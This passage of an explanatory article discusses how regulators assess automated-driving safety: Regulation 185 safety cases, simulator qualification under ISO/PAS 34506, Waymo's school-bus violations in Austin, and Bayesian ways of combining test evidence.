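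The global template has no such date. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explained in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that countries are expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of it, and must give the forum a reason if they can't. China's representative said its national rules would build on the template and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

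Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both sets of rules require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. They must do this in a *safety case*, a document that supports claims about the vehicle with arguments and evidence. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety, monitor their vehicles after launch and report serious events.

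A safety case might include the claim that the vehicle merges safely at yield signs. Simulated merges over a wide range of gaps in traffic would be part of the evidence. Track runs near the calculated limit would show whether the real brakes match the simulated ones, and road data would show which gaps the vehicle encounters and how other drivers react.

The rules don't set a maximum crash rate that a manufacturer must prove before launch. Japan's representative told the forum in March that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Manufacturers would also explain how they define the competent and careful human driver used for comparison, and assessors would not presume that any one approach is better, under proposed guidance summarised in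 GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

Manufacturers have to show that their tests cover the operational design domain. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs. Manufacturers have to explain how they chose their scenarios and what measures and targets they used. Assessors then check whether the simulated, track and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case. The tests must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. Li and colleagues' method addresses some critical situations but excludes vehicle defects.

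Foretellix also says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. This is overstated, since road testing is one of the three required kinds of evidence, but mileage alone is not enough. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how often the vehicle will fail.

### A standard for the simulator itself

Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, but no international method for doing so existed until ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a "publicly available specification" (PAS), on 7 October. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the specification qualifies a simulator at three levels: its performance, how developers built it, and how testers use it.

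For the merging tests, evidence of performance might be a comparison of simulated and measured stopping distances. Evidence about the process might include records of how developers check each new version. Evidence about use might show that testers trained on the simulator use it only for the speeds and road conditions it has been checked for. These are examples, not requirements from the standard. The levels need separate checks because a simulator that is accurate on dry roads can still give misleading results if a tester uses it for icy ones.

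The standard covers *closed-loop* tests, in which the autopilot's actions affect what happens next, and *open-loop* tests, in which they don't, such as when the autopilot receives a fixed recording. It doesn't apply to individual models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or to the autopilot's performance. A qualified simulator can therefore support an application under Regulation 185, but its qualification isn't evidence that the vehicle is safe.

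It is too early to know how well the scheme works. Daniel Quirke of the autonomous driving company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, welcomed it and said he looked forward to seeing it cover the latest simulation methods.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo's experience with school buses shows how a fault can continue after a company believes it has fixed it. American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis passed such buses in Georgia and Texas. Some slowed or stopped before driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

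NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that Waymo identified a software problem and had updated all its vehicles by 17 November. The company believed its cars now handled encounters with school buses better than human drivers. In December it announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles covering the same software.

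On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo about 19 violations. The Washington Times reported in *Waymo recalling software self driving cars amid federal probe* that five had happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 by mid-January.

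It isn't clear from these reports what tests the update passed before Waymo released it, so the case doesn't prove that the update wrongly passed a test in simulation. But it shows that a developer's confidence in a fix is weak evidence that the fix works, even when the developer has a large fleet on the road.

One of the later incidents also had a cause that tests of the driving software alone could miss. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car in Austin sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan on 12 January 2026. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past a school bus while its stop arms were still out. To catch this kind of failure, tests have to include the remote staff and the mistakes they can make.

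Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that none of the incidents involved a collision and that Waymo said it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. School Bus Fleet reported that Austin had recorded thousands of these violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But there are also far more human drivers, so these counts don't show who is safer without the number of stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo's 24 violations would be a rate of 2.4% if its cars met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.024% if they met 100,000.

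Waymo's overall crash record is much better evidence. By June 2026, its cars had been in roughly three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 57 expected over the same distance at the human benchmark rate. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the roads where they operate. It doesn't show that they handle every situation well. A crash record leaves out failures in which nobody is hit, such as passing a stopped school bus, and a rare type of failure has little effect on the total even if it is serious.

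A safety claim also depends on the benchmark. Ordinary crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas Regulation 185 uses a competent and careful driver as its standard. A system could be safer than the average driver and still not meet that standard.

### Whether several kinds of evidence are enough

Li and colleagues doubt that testing alone can guarantee the safety of today's autopilots. They describe research on testing as fragmented, with no unified approach to validating a whole system. Developers and regulators accept that each kind of test has gaps, and they rely on combining tests, engineering reviews and road data so that one source can make up for the weaknesses of another.

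*Bayesian* methods offer a formal way to do this. An assessor starts with a degree of belief based on earlier evidence and updates it as results come in. Suppose that simulation and track tests make an assessor 90% sure that an autopilot fails once per million kilometres, with a 10% chance that it fails three times. A drive of a million kilometres without a failure has a probability of about 37% in the better case and 5% in the worse one. After such a drive, the assessor can be

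(0.9 × 0.37) / (0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 98.5%

sure of the better case. The rule of three, which ignores earlier evidence, would require three times the distance for a limit of one per million kilometres. But an assessor who started out only 50% sure would be at 88% after the same drive. Zhao and colleagues say that such methods can sometimes give enough confidence from limited data, and that finding suitable starting beliefs for automated vehicles is still an open problem.

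Combining evidence also helps less when the sources omit the same scenarios. If the engineers who list the scenarios don't think of a school bus that stops, starts to move and stops again, both the simulations and the track tests will omit it, and a thousand passes in each won't show how the vehicle handles it. Road driving is more independent because nobody chooses what the vehicle encounters, but a small fleet may not encounter such a bus for months.

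Practical limits also influence how much road testing manufacturers do. Betschinske and colleagues cite a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, under which cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over would need about as much road testing as today's driver assistance systems. If manufacturers calculated the distance for self-driving cars the way they do for assistance systems, it would be too long to drive. The draft's figure is therefore a judgement about what is reasonable, and driving that distance wouldn't demonstrate a particular failure rate.

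I think the regulators' approach is defensible if companies begin with few vehicles and expand only as road data accumulate. Monitoring after launch then provides evidence that was missing at approval, but passengers and other road users bear some of the risk while a company collects it. Each software update also makes the earlier data less applicable to the updated vehicle.
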